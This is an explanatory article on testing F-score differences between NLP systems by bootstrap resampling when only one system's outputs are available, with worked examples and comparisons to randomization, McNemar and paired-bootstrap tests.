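# Testing F-score differences by bootstrap resampling when only one system's outputs are available

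## What is an F-score difference, and why might it be due to chance?

Researchers compare classifiers, programs that assign labels to words, sentences or documents, by running them on the same test set and checking their labels against those of human annotators. In language processing, the score is often an F-score, a number from 0 to 100 that combines how many of a program's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. When two systems get different F-scores, one may really be better, or the difference may come from the particular texts in the test set. Significance tests estimate how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, and most of them need the individual decisions of both systems.

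Researchers often have the outputs of only one system, meaning its decision on every test item. Suppose a researcher's own system scores 93.3 and an earlier paper reports 92.8 for a rival on the same test set. The researcher has the outputs of their own system but only the published score for the rival. Tjong Kim Sang (2002), in *Memory-Based Shallow Parsing*, described this situation as usual and used bootstrap resampling, which draws many artificial test sets from one system's outputs to see how much its score varies.

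### Precision, recall and the F-score

The F-score suits tasks in which a system finds things in text, such as noun phrases or the names of people and companies (named entities). One of Tjong Kim Sang's examples is a newspaper sentence about the price of gold in Hong Kong. It has 17 tokens, counting punctuation and the dollar sign, and six noun phrases: "early trading", "Hong Kong", "Monday", "gold", "$366.50" and "an ounce". Researchers call the annotators' answers gold answers, so this sentence has six gold phrases.

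Suppose annotators mark six phrases in a text, called the gold phrases, and a system marks five. The system marks "trading" where the annotators have "early trading", and it misses "Monday". Its other four phrases are right. A phrase counts as correct only if it matches a gold phrase exactly, so correct = 4, found = 5 and gold = 6. Precision is the share of found phrases that are correct, 4/5 or 80%. Recall is the share of gold phrases that the system marked correctly, 4/6 or 67%.

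Accuracy is the share of all processed items that received the right label. To compute it here, one must first turn the phrases into a label for each token. A common scheme labels tokens inside a phrase I and tokens outside O, and uses B only for the first token of a phrase that directly follows another phrase. With this scheme, the imaginary system gets 15 of 17 tokens right, or 88%. A variant puts B on the first token of every phrase, and the same output then gets 14 right, or 82%. Tjong Kim Sang objected to accuracy because it depends on the labelling scheme, and because it gives credit for half-found phrases and for every word the system correctly left outside any phrase. Credit for words outside phrases can dominate the score. If 2% of the tokens in a text belong to company names, a system that never finds a name has an accuracy of 98% and a recall of zero.

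The general F-score combines precision and recall with a weight, β:

F_β = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this becomes F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a system with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%. "F-score" normally means F1 unless a paper gives another β.

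A simpler form comes from writing precision as correct/found and recall as correct/gold. The top of the F1 fraction is then 2 × correct² / (found × gold), and the bottom is correct × (found + gold) / (found × gold). Cancelling what they share leaves

F1 = 2 × correct / (found + gold)

For the example sentence, that is 8/11, or 72.7%. The same substitution in the general formula gives (β² + 1) × correct / (found + β² × gold). A large β gives the gold count more weight, so the score approaches correct/gold, which is recall. When β = 0, the score is correct/found, which is precision. Recall is lower than precision in the example, so the score falls to 69.0% with β = 2 and rises to 76.9% with β = 0.5.

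A β above 1 therefore favours recall. This agrees with Van Rijsbergen's original definition in *Information Retrieval* (1979), where β is how many times as much importance a user attaches to recall as to precision. Tjong Kim Sang mistakenly writes that a β above 1 gives precision more weight. The error does not affect the paper's results, which all use β = 1, but a reader who relied on it to choose another β would favour the wrong measure.

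Van Rijsbergen worked on document search, where the irrelevant documents that a search engine correctly leaves out are of no interest, so they are not counted in the F-score. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) accept the F-score for such problems but object to its use for classification in general, where mistakes on both classes matter. They found that many publications use it only because others in the field do. The F-score suits the task of finding phrases or names, because there is no natural count of the phrases that a system correctly left unmarked.

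### Why F1 is harder to test than accuracy

Accuracy is a proportion. On 2,000 test items, the denominator is 2,000 whatever the system does, and each item adds either one or zero to the numerator. If the items are independent, the number of correct ones follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Textbooks have long included tests for such proportions. Recall is nearly as easy to test, since each gold item is either found or missed.

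The denominator of F1 is the found count plus the gold count, and neither is fixed across test sets. The found count depends on the system's decisions, so one extra wrong phrase lowers the score even though the correct count stays the same. The gold count depends on the texts, since another 17-token sentence might have three noun phrases or seven. The numerator and denominator are also not independent, because every correct phrase is also a found phrase and a gold phrase. F1 is thus a ratio of two quantities that both vary from one test set to the next, and tests designed for averages over items do not apply to it. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, had the same problem with precision and F-score, and used simple matched tests for recall only.

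Formulas do exist. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, start from the number of items that are gold, found or both, here called v. In the example v is 7: four correct phrases, one spurious and two missed. Once v is given, the number of correct items can again be treated as binomial, and F1 depends only on the proportion q = correct/v, through F1 = 2q / (1 + q). With q = 4/7 this returns the 8/11 from before. For large test sets they give the typical sampling error of F1 as the square root of

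F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1)² / (2v)

with F1 written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula rests on independent items, and phrase finding strains that assumption. Marking "trading" for "early trading" is a single mistake, yet it produces a spurious phrase and a missed phrase together. The formula is still good enough for a rough idea of the sizes involved.

### The test set as a sample

Suppose the test set behind the scores of 93.3 and 92.8 has 2,000 gold phrases, and each system marks 2,000. The first system then has 1,866 phrases right and the second 1,856, a difference of ten. That difference is exact for this test set, so no significance test is needed to establish it.

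Researchers almost always want to use those 2,000 phrases to make a claim about a population, meaning all text of the relevant kind, including text that nobody has written yet. As Lam and colleagues explain, this assumes that the test items and future items come from the same distribution, so that the score on the test set is an estimate of the score in the population. Tjong Kim Sang's test set was one section of a hand-parsed collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. It can represent similar newspaper prose, although it was not randomly sampled from such prose.

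A second test set of the same size would contain different sentences, some easier and some harder, so the same system would get a slightly different score on it. The typical size of this sampling variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over repeated test sets. For an accuracy p on n independent items, it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so a system with 90% accuracy on 2,000 items has a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. For the F1 of 93.3, the formula of Lam and colleagues gives 0.41 points (v is 2,134, from 1,866 correct, 134 spurious and 134 missed phrases). If the system's true score were exactly 93.3, it would score below 92.9 or above 93.7 on about a third of test sets of this size. A gap of half a point could therefore easily be due to chance.

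The standard error falls only with the square root of the test set's size, so four times as many phrases would cut it in half, to 0.20 points. Tjong Kim Sang's own noun phrase finder scored 93.34, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points across resamples.

A confidence interval uses the standard error to put a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above, here from 92.5 to 94.1. If a researcher could draw 1,000 test sets and compute an interval from each, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true score. Statisticians call the actual share the coverage, and for a poor method it can be well below 95%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the percentage describes the intervals over the long run and does not apply to any single one.

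### Null hypotheses and p-values

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. When Yeh compares two systems, the null hypothesis is that the new technique is no different from the old one. A researcher who has only a published score can test the narrower hypothesis that the true F1 of their own system is 92.8, the figure in the rival's paper. This treats 92.8 as a fixed number, although the rival's score also came from a sample.

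The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and everything else the test assumes, were true. For example, under the null hypothesis that a coin is fair, the probability of five heads in five tosses is 1/32, or about 3%. In the F-score example, the observed 93.3 is 0.5 points, or 1.2 standard errors, above the hypothesised 92.8. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a score at least that far above is about 11%. On a test set four times the size, the same difference would be 2.4 standard errors, and the p-value would be below 1%. By convention, researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 5% or less, so this difference would be significant on the larger test set but not on the smaller one.

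These figures come from one-sided tests, which count only surprises in one direction, here five heads or a score well above 92.8. A two-sided test counts surprises in both directions. The chance that five tosses all land on the same side, heads or tails, is 1/16, or about 6%, so five heads is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one. For the F-scores, 11% becomes 22%. The two-sided figure need not be exactly double. Yeh compared two methods of finding grammatical modifiers, with precisions of 49% and 64%, using a test that randomly swaps outputs between the systems, and got p-values of 3% one-sided and 4% two-sided. A researcher has to choose the direction before seeing which system came out ahead, because choosing it afterwards makes the p-value too small.

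A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two systems are equally good, so it is not the probability that they are. Greenland and colleagues put this misreading first in their list of 25. Suppose researchers run 100 comparisons, with no real difference in 80 of them, and the test detects half of the 20 real differences. At the 5% level, they can expect four false alarms and ten true detections, so four of the 14 significant results, or 29%, would come from equally good systems. The true proportion depends on how often new systems are better to begin with, which researchers cannot learn from the test set. Yeh therefore calls the question they can answer with a test a proxy for the one they would like to ask, which is how probable it is that the new technique is better.

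The opposite mistake is to treat a large p-value as proof that the two systems are equally good. In the example, the two-sided p-value is 22%, and the confidence interval, from 92.5 to 94.1, contains the rival's published score of 92.8. But it also contains 94.0, so the outputs are compatible with a true score more than a point above the rival's.

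## How does resampling one system's decisions give bounds for its score?

The standard error of 0.41 points for the score of 93.3 came from a formula that treats each decision as independent. Bootstrap resampling estimates the standard error without a formula, and it works for F1 as easily as for accuracy.

### The idea behind the bootstrap

*Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap as a general way to estimate how much a statistic varies from sample to sample. Since researchers usually cannot collect new test sets, Efron used the sample in place of the population. The computer draws n items with replacement from the n observed items, each with probability 1/n, so some items appear two or three times in the resample and others not at all. In a resample of 2,000 sentences, about 37% of the original sentences are missing and another 37% appear exactly once. Without replacement,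 every resample would be the original test set in a different order, and the score would never change.

Efron argues that the calculation would be exactly right if the population looked just like the sample, so it should be nearly right if the sample resembles the population. In that case, resampled scores differ from the observed score by about as much as the observed score is likely to differ from the true score. If most resampled scores lie within 0.4 points of the observed score, the observed score probably lies within about 0.4 points of the true score. However, resampling cannot show whether the observed score is too high or too low. If the test set happens to be easy, the resamples are easy too, and their scores centre on a figure that is too high.

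The usual technique before 1979 was the jackknife, which recomputes a statistic after leaving out one item at a time. Efron showed that the bootstrap estimates the variance of a median correctly in large samples, while the jackknife does not. In a simulation of 200 samples with only 13 numbers each, the bootstrap's estimates of the median's typical error averaged 1.01, fairly close to the true value of 0.95. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.31, so a single small sample could easily put the error a third too high or too low.

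Tjong Kim Sang took the method from Eric Noreen's textbook *Computer-Intensive Methods for Testing Hypotheses* (1989), choosing it over Yeh's randomization test because that test needs every system's outputs and researchers usually have only their own. The method also suits F1 because it makes no assumption about the form of the metric, as Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström point out in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024). A researcher can compute F1 on each of 10,000 resamples in the same way as on the original data.

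### The algorithm

For a system that finds phrases, the one-system bootstrap has these steps:

1. For every sentence in the test set, store three counts: correct phrases, found phrases and gold phrases.
2. Draw sentences at random with replacement until there are as many draws as the test set has sentences.
3. Add up each of the three counts over the drawn sentences. A sentence that came up twice counts twice.
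4. Compute F1 = 2 × correct / (found + gold) from the totals, and save it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 10,000.
6. Sort the saved scores from lowest to highest.
7. Read off the scores that cut off 5% at each end. With 10,000 resamples, these are the 500th score from the bottom and the 500th from the top.

The two scores from step 7 are the bounds. If another system's published score lies outside them, the researcher calls the two systems significantly different.

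The system runs only once, on the real test set. After that, the computer only adds up stored counts, which takes seconds. The bounds therefore describe how the score of one finished system varies with the choice of test sentences, and do not include the variation from retraining it.

The last column of this table shows one possible resample of a five-sentence test set. The computer drew sentences 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5.

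| Sentence | Correct | Found | Gold | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total in the test set | 7 | 9 | 10 | |
| Total in the resample | 8 | 9 | 11 | 5 |

On the real test set, F1 is 2 × 7 / (9 + 10) = 14/19, or 73.7%. In the resample, sentence 1 counts twice and sentence 2 drops out, so F1 is 2 × 8 / (9 + 11) = 16/20, or 80%. The gold count rose from 10 to 11 although the number of sentences stayed at five, so the bootstrap automatically accounts for variation in the gold count between test sets.

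Step 3 adds up the counts before step 4 divides. Averaging the F1 scores of the separate sentences would give a different measure, which is 63.8% for the five sentences here. That average would be undefined if any sentence had no found and no gold phrases, because its F1 would be 0/0.

There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ways to draw five sentences from five, few enough to score them all instead of simulating. The scores run from 0%, when all five draws are sentence 3, to 100%, when all five are sentence 1. The 5% point is 46.2% and the 95% point is 88.0%, so five sentences leave the true score very uncertain. The lower bound is 27 points below the observed score of 73.7% and the upper bound is 14 points above it. Adding and subtracting a standard error would give symmetric bounds and hide this difference.

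### The 2002 noun phrase example

Tjong Kim Sang applied the method to a memory-based learner that finds noun phrases in newspaper text. The learner stores its training examples and labels a new word according to the most similar ones. It ran with several labelling schemes, and a majority vote decided where each phrase began and ended. The test set was section 20 of the *Wall Street Journal* collection. Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra's *Representing Text Chunks* reports 47,377 words for this section, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.conll2000chunking* lists 2,012 sentences.

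The program had a precision of 94.01% and a recall of 92.67%, for an F1 of 93.34. Tjong Kim Sang then drew 10,000 resamples of sentences, each the size of the test set. Their mean F1 was 93.33, with a standard deviation of 0.24. F1 was 92.93 or lower in 5% of the resamples and 93.73 or higher in another 5%, so these two values were the bounds.

Tjong Kim Sang compared the system's score, 93.34, with six published scores on the same test set. Two were above the upper bound: 94.22, from Kudoh and Matsumoto's support vector machines in 2001, and 93.86, from a combination of five learning methods that he had helped to build. Three were below the lower bound: 92.8 from Muñoz and colleagues in 1999, 92.03 from Ramshaw and Marcus in 1995, and 91.6 from Argamon-Engelson and colleagues in 1999. He judged these five scores significantly different from 93.34. The sixth, 93.26, was inside the bounds.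 It came from an earlier version of the same program, without automatic feature selection, so the experiment gave no good evidence that feature selection had helped.

Tjong Kim Sang also produced the outputs of that earlier version, and could presumably have used a test that needs both systems' outputs. This is clearer in another experiment in the paper, which used the training sections to compare several set-ups for finding phrases of all types. Tjong Kim Sang had the outputs of every set-up. The best one scored 92.76, and 8,000 resamples gave bounds of 92.60 and 92.90. Tjong Kim Sang called it significantly better than all the set-ups that used simpler strategies, which scored 92.40 at most. Missing outputs explain why the paper resampled only one system when comparing with other people's published scores, but not why it did so here.

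Tjong Kim Sang took the bounds from the sorted scores because it was not clear that F1 follows a normal distribution. In this case the distribution was nearly normal. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, which is 0.39 points here, and the actual bounds were both 0.40 points away. Such close agreement is common when the test set has thousands of sentences and the score is well below 100. On a small test set, the distribution can be far from normal, as the five-sentence example shows.

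The mean score of the resamples, 93.33, was 0.01 points below the observed score. This difference estimates the score's bias, meaning its tendency to come out too high or too low on average (Hesterberg, 2014, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*), and here it is negligible. Some researchers report the mean of the resamples as the score itself, as *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* does for several measures, using 1,000 resamples. Hesterberg advises against this because the mean of the resamples has about twice the bias of the observed score. The observed score is also the one that other researchers can reproduce.

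### Accuracy and the binomial formula

For accuracy, theory gives the answer that the simulation would approach. Suppose a system labels n words and gets a share p of them right. Each draw from these words then has a probability p of being a correct one, so the number of correct words in a resample follows the binomial distribution. The standard deviation of the resampled accuracies is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

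Efron used this standard error as the simplest example of the bootstrap, to show that the method agrees with a result statisticians already knew.

The formula can be applied to figures from Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra, whose earlier noun phrase finder correctly labelled 97.58% of the 47,377 words in section 20. The standard error is √(0.9758 × 0.0242 / 47,377), or 0.07 percentage points, so the 5% and 95% points are about 97.46% and 97.70%. Ramshaw and Marcus reported an accuracy of 97.37% on the same words, so the two systems differ significantly by this test.

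The F-scores of the same two systems, 92.37 and 92.03, lead to the opposite conclusion. If the standard deviation of 0.24 from the 2002 experiment is roughly right for the higher-scoring system too, its bounds would be near 91.97 and 92.77, and 92.03 would lie inside them. The conclusions may differ partly because accuracy and F-score count different things. But the binomial calculation also treats the 47,377 words as independent decisions, which they are not. A system that analyses a sentence's structure incorrectly can get several neighbouring labels wrong at once, so accuracy varies more between test sets than the formula indicates. Drawing whole sentences and storing the correct and total words for each would keep such errors together, and drawing whole articles would keep still more of them together.

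### An approximate standard error for F1

One can derive a similar formula for F1. As before, v is the number of phrases that appear in the system's output, the gold standard or both, and q = correct/v. If the v phrases are independent, q is a proportion with variance q(1 − q)/v. F1, written F here, equals 2q/(1 + q), so it depends only on q.

A small change in q changes F by that amount times the slope of this curve, which is 2/(1 + q)². Statisticians call this step the delta method. The variance of F is therefore approximately the variance of q times the square of the slope. To write everything in terms of F, one turns the relation around to get q = F/(2 − F), and this gives

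slope = (2 − F)²/2

q(1 − q) = 2F(1 − F)/(2 − F)²

Multiplying the squared slope by q(1 − q)/v gives F(1 − F)(2 − F)²/(2v), the variance that Lam and colleagues use.

The last step replaces v with counts that are easier to find. Correct phrases are both found and gold, so v = found + gold − correct. Since F = 2 × correct / (found + gold), the correct count is F × (found + gold)/2, which means that v = (found + gold)(2 − F)/2. Putting this into the variance cancels one factor of 2 − F and leaves

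SE = √(F(1 − F)(2 − F)/(found + gold))

For a score of 93.3 with 2,000 found and 2,000 gold phrases, this is √(0.0667/4,000), or 0.41 points, the same as before.

We can check the formula against bootstrap bounds from a 2003 competition in finding names. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, report that the best English system had an F1 of 88.76, and that the middle 90% of its resampled scores lay within about 0.7 points of this. The test set had 5,648 gold names, and the system's precision and recall imply that it marked about 5,620. With these figures, the formula gives a standard error of 0.31 points, which multiplied by 1.645 gives bounds of 0.5 points on either side of the score. This range is more than a quarter narrower than the bootstrap range.

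Paired mistakes, such as a name with the wrong boundary or type, could account for this, because the formula counts the spurious name and the missed name as two independent errors. If every mistake were of this kind, the found and gold counts would be equal, F1 would equal recall, and its standard error would be √(F(1 − F)/gold). For the 2003 system this is 0.42 points, which gives a range of 0.7 points on either side, as in the bootstrap. In practice some names are simply missed, and errors also cluster in difficult sentences, so the close match is partly luck. For a quick estimate it makes sense to compute both versions. With 2,000 found and 2,000 gold phrases and a score of 93.3, the standard error is 0.41 points if the errors are treated as independent and 0.56 if they are all paired.

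Researchers still use such formulas. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* uses the bootstrap for every measure except F1, for which it uses a delta-method formula on the grounds that precision and recall are correlated. The bootstrap can also handle that correlation, because each resampled item keeps all its counts, so the resamples reflect the relationship between precision and recall in the test set.

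### Why 5% in each tail makes a 10% test

Tjong Kim Sang's bounds exclude the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the resampled scores, so the paper calls the range from 92.60 to 92.90 a 90% interval. A reader who sees "5%" next to "significant" may still mistake the comparison for a test at the usual 5% level.

Suppose a system's true score equals a rival's published score. If the bounds work as they should, the lower bound will be above the published score on about 5% of test sets, and the system will seem better than the rival. On another 5%, the upper bound will be below it, and the system will seem worse. A researcher who counts both outcomes as significant will therefore wrongly report a difference on about 10% of test sets. The 5% level applies only to a one-sided test, in which the researcher uses only one of the bounds.

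For a two-sided test at the 5% level, each tail should hold 2.5% of the resampled scores, which is now the more common choice. For example, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of 2,000 resamples as the limits of a 95% interval for F1.

The stricter level would not have changed Tjong Kim Sang's conclusions. The 2002 paper does not give the 2.5% and 97.5% points, but because the resampled scores were close to normally distributed, these points should lie about 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, near 92.86 and 93.80. The published scores of 92.8 and 93.86 are just outside these limits. At the 1% level, the limits would be near 92.7 and 93.95, and both scores would be inside. The other three differences, of 0.88 points or more, would remain significant.

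The bounds can be used to test the null hypothesis that the system's true score equals the published score of 92.8. The test should measure how surprising 93.34 would be if the true score were 92.8, but the resampled scores centre on 93.34, so they show how surprising 92.8 would be instead. The two results agree if scores vary about as much around 92.8 as around 93.34. By the formula for the standard error of F1, the variation around 92.8 is only 4% larger, so the difference matters little here. It matters more when the scores are far apart or the distribution is lopsided, and statisticians have developed other types of interval for such cases.

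Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, compared the two approaches for a single classifier and a fixed benchmark score. They calculated the distribution of F1 from binomial distributions instead of resampling. In one simulation, the classifier's true F1 was 0.72, the benchmark was 0.615, and the test set had 150 items, 60 of them positive. A test built around the benchmark detected the difference in 91.6% of the simulated test sets, and the classifier's 95% interval excluded the benchmark in 90.3%. Using the interval therefore loses little power, and it also shows how large the difference might be. Ferrer and colleagues also recommend intervals over tests, because an interval shows every value that a test would fail to reject.

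### How many resamples to draw

Two researchers who bootstrap the same outputs will get slightly different bounds because their computers draw different sentences. This Monte Carlo error shrinks as the number of resamples grows. More resamples do not reduce sampling error, which comes from the test set. If 1,000 resamples give bounds 0.8 points apart, a million will also give bounds about 0.8 points apart.

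The bounds are harder to estimate precisely than the standard deviation because they depend on the few scores near each end. With r resamples, the true share of scores beyond a nominal 5% bound has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/r). This has the following effect for roughly normal scores with a standard deviation of 0.24, as in the 2002 example.

| Resamples | Typical Monte Carlo error of a bound | Likely true share beyond a 5% bound |
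|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.03 points | 2.3% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 points | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The 2003 competition used 250 resamples per system, and its organisers rounded the bounds to a tenth of a point, which is a suitable precision for that many resamples. The best system's resampled scores varied more than those in the table, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 points, so each bound had a Monte Carlo error of about 0.06 points. This error is too small to explain why the bootstrap range was 0.2 points wider on each side than the formula's.

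Advice on the number of resamples has changed as computers have become faster. Hesterberg reports that Efron and Tibshirani recommended 1,000 for confidence intervals in 1993, and thought 200 or even 25 enough for a standard error. Their reasoning was that Monte Carlo error hardly matters if sampling error is much larger. Hesterberg objects that a second analyst with the same data should not reach a different conclusion because of the random draws, and that computer time is now cheap. For a 95% interval, Hesterberg asks how many resamples it takes for the true share beyond a bound to be between 2.25% and 2.75% with 95% probability. The condition is

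1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/r) ≤ 0.0025

which requires r to be about 15,000. The same precision for 5% tails, a true share between 4.5% and 5.5%, takes about 7,300. Hesterberg suggests 10,000 for routine use. If the scores are close to normal, one can also compute the bounds from the standard deviation, and 5,000 are then enough.

Tjong Kim Sang's 10,000 resamples were therefore enough for the comparisons in the paper. The closest published score, 93.86, was 0.13 points above the upper bound, about 25 times the Monte Carlo error. If another system had scored 92.92, 0.01 points below the lower bound, a second run could have reversed the conclusion. Hesterberg recommends drawing more resamples in such borderline cases. This would settle which side of the bound 92.92 is on, but the evidence for a difference would be almost the same on either side.

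## How do tests that use both systems' outputs work, and how do they compare?

The difference between two systems' scores comes mainly from the items on which they disagree. With both systems' outputs, a researcher can examine those items and calculate how often chance would divide them so unevenly between the systems. The one-system bootstrap cannot use this information.

### The randomization test

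Under Yeh's null hypothesis, any response that only one of the two systems gave could just as easily have come from the other. For F1, the test has these steps:

1. Score both systems on the test set and record the difference in F1.
2. Collect every response, right or wrong, that one system gave and the other did not.
3. Toss a fair coin for each collected response to decide which system gets it. Responses that both systems gave stay with both.
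4. Compute F1 for both systems again and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the shuffles whose difference is at least as large as the one in step 1.

If nc of nt shuffles reach the observed difference, the p-value is at most (nc + 1)/(nt + 1). The added ones count the real outputs, which are also one possible arrangement. They also keep the p-value above zero, and with 999 shuffles the smallest possible value is 0.001.

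There are 2ⁿ ways to reassign n responses. Yeh tried all of them when n was 20 or less. For larger n, he drew 2²⁰ (1,048,576) shuffles at random.

His worked example uses the two methods of finding grammatical modifiers whose precisions were 49% and 64%. The test set had 103 gold relations, and the methods gave these responses:

| | Both methods | Only method I | Only method II |
|---|---|---|---|
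| Correct | 19 | 28 | 6 |
| Spurious | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Method I found 95 relations, 47 of them correct, for an F1 of 2 × 47 / (95 + 103), or 47.5%. Method II found 39, 25 of them correct, for an F1 of 35.2%, which is 12.3 points lower.

Each shuffle leaves the 24 shared responses in place and reassigns the other 28 + 6 + 43 + 9 = 86. One shuffle might give method I 19 of the 34 correct responses and 27 of the 52 spurious ones, and method II the rest. The F-scores would then be 43.9% and 40.7%, a difference of 3.2 points. Of the 1,048,576 shuffles, 14,794 gave method I a lead of at least 12.3 points. The p-value is at most 14,795/1,048,577, or 0.014, so the difference is significant at the 5% level in this one-sided test.

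The same shuffles also test recall and precision. A difference at least as large as method I's lead in recall appeared in only 96 shuffles (p ≤ 0.00009), and one at least as large as method II's lead in precision appeared in 25,770 (p ≤ 0.025). Yeh repeated the run with new random numbers and got similar results.

For precision, a standard chi-squared test, which assumes the two methods' results are independent, gave a two-sided p-value between 10% and 20%, while the randomization test gave 4%. The chi-squared test failed to detect the difference because systems tested on the same text tend to succeed on the same items, so a test that assumes independence overestimates how much the difference varies.

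The Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions in extracting facts from news messages, were already using randomization on F-scores in the early 1990s, starting with the third conference. Chinchor's *Statistical Significance of MUC-6 Results* describes the procedure at the sixth, with 10,000 shuffles for each pair of systems and a 1% threshold. Chinchor swapped all of a system's responses to a message together, which allows for related errors within a message, whereas Yeh's version assumes that every response is independent.

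In the name-finding task, two systems with F-scores of 67.62 and 59.38 did not differ significantly. A system could also be indistinguishable from both of its neighbours while those neighbours differed significantly from each other. Chinchor therefore warned readers against ranking the systems by F-score. The organisers could make all these comparisons because every team had submitted its outputs.

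### Where the test fails without the rival's outputs

Without the rival's outputs, the procedure stops at step 2. Suppose method II's developers had published only its precision and recall. From those scores and the total of 103 gold relations, a reader could work out that method II found 25 correct relations and 14 spurious ones, but not how many of those 25 are among the 47 that method I found.

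The two methods could share anywhere from none to all 25 of the correct responses and from none to all 14 of the spurious ones, so the number of responses to shuffle could range from 56 to 134. With more responses to shuffle, large differences arise by chance more often. The p-value for the same two F-scores would be roughly 0.3% with the greatest possible overlap and 6.5% with none. A reader with only method II's F-score would know even less, because many combinations of correct and spurious counts give 35.2%.

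### McNemar's test for accuracy

For accuracy, a researcher can replace the shuffling with McNemar's test, a short calculation published in 1947. It uses only two counts: b, the number of items that only the first system got right, and c, the number that only the second got right. If the systems are equally accurate, each of these b + c disagreements is as likely to favour one system as the other. The exact p-value is then the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as b and c.

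When the counts are large, one can instead compute

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and compare it with the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

Lecture slides by O'Connor (2018), *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, illustrate the exact version with 30 disagreements, of which one classifier gets only 10 right. The probability of 10 or fewer heads in 30 tosses is 4.9%, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives 9.9%. For the same counts, the formula gives 100/30 = 3.33 and a p-value of 6.8%, so the approximation is still rough with 30 disagreements.

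Items that both systems got right or both got wrong do not affect the result. On a test set of 2,000 items, splits of 20 to 10 and 105 to 95 are both a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy, but for the second split the formula gives 0.5 and a p-value of 48%. Published accuracies give b − c but only bounds on b + c, so they may not be enough to determine whether a difference is significant.

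The same calculation works for recall. In Yeh's example, method I alone found 28 of the gold relations and method II alone found 6. The chance of at least 28 heads in 34 tosses is 0.0098%, close to the 0.0092% from shuffling (96 of 1,048,576 shuffles), because shuffling the correct responses amounts to tossing a coin for each. McNemar's test does not cover precision and F1, which also depend on spurious responses.

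### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap extends the resampling procedure of the previous section to two systems. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) describes it for translation systems. The test scores both systems on each resample and records which one scores higher. If one system scores higher on at least 95% of the resamples, Koehn concludes that it is better at the 95% level.

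Both systems must be scored on the same drawn sentences because some sentences are harder than others. A resample full of hard sentences usually lowers both scores, and much of this effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The one-system bootstrap lacks the rival's outputs, so it cannot compute the rival's score on each resample and instead compares every resampled score with the same published figure.

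Koehn checked the method on systems that translated into English from different languages. He measured their quality with BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. He treated the scores on 30,000 sentences as the truth, then applied the test to much smaller sets. The Spanish system was 2.0 points better than the Danish one on all 30,000 sentences, and the test detected this in 65 of 100 sets of 300 sentences. The Portuguese system was only 0.5 points better than the Danish one, and the test reached the right conclusion in 12 sets, the wrong one in 1, and no conclusion in 87.

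In 394 comparisons, across all nine pairs of systems and all test set sizes, one system won between 95% and 97.9% of the resamples. That system was truly better in 98% of these comparisons. This result is reassuring, but it does not show how often the test would wrongly favor one of two equally good systems, because every pair in the experiment had a real difference. If half of the pairs had been equally good, a larger share of the conclusions would have been wrong.

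The resamples also give a confidence interval for the difference. In *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, Bestgen (2022) recommends reporting this interval instead of stating whether the difference is significant. In one comparison of programs that detect opinions in laptop reviews, the estimated difference in accuracy was almost 5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to about 8 points. The difference was significant, but the true advantage could be too small to matter in practice. Bestgen notes that researchers can rarely compute such intervals for other people's systems, and suggests that anyone who tests a system on a public dataset should publish its outputs.

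### Why the differences must centre on zero

Getting a p-value from the paired bootstrap requires knowing how the difference in F-score would vary if the systems were equally good, in which case it would be zero on average. But the resamples come from a test set on which one system did better, so their differences centre on the observed difference.

Suppose system A leads system B by 0.5 points, and the resampled differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. About half of the resampled differences will be 0.5 or more. This would be true for any lead and any test set, so that share can't be used to judge significance. Subtracting 0.5 from every resampled difference moves the centre to zero, and the one-sided p-value is the share that are still at least 0.5. These are the resamples in which A led by at least 1.0 points before the subtraction, which is two standard deviations above the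 original centre. If the distribution is normal, the p-value is about 2.3%.

*An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) applies this rule by counting the resampled differences that are at least twice the observed difference. The rule assumes that the differences would have the same spread and shape around zero as they have around 0.5.

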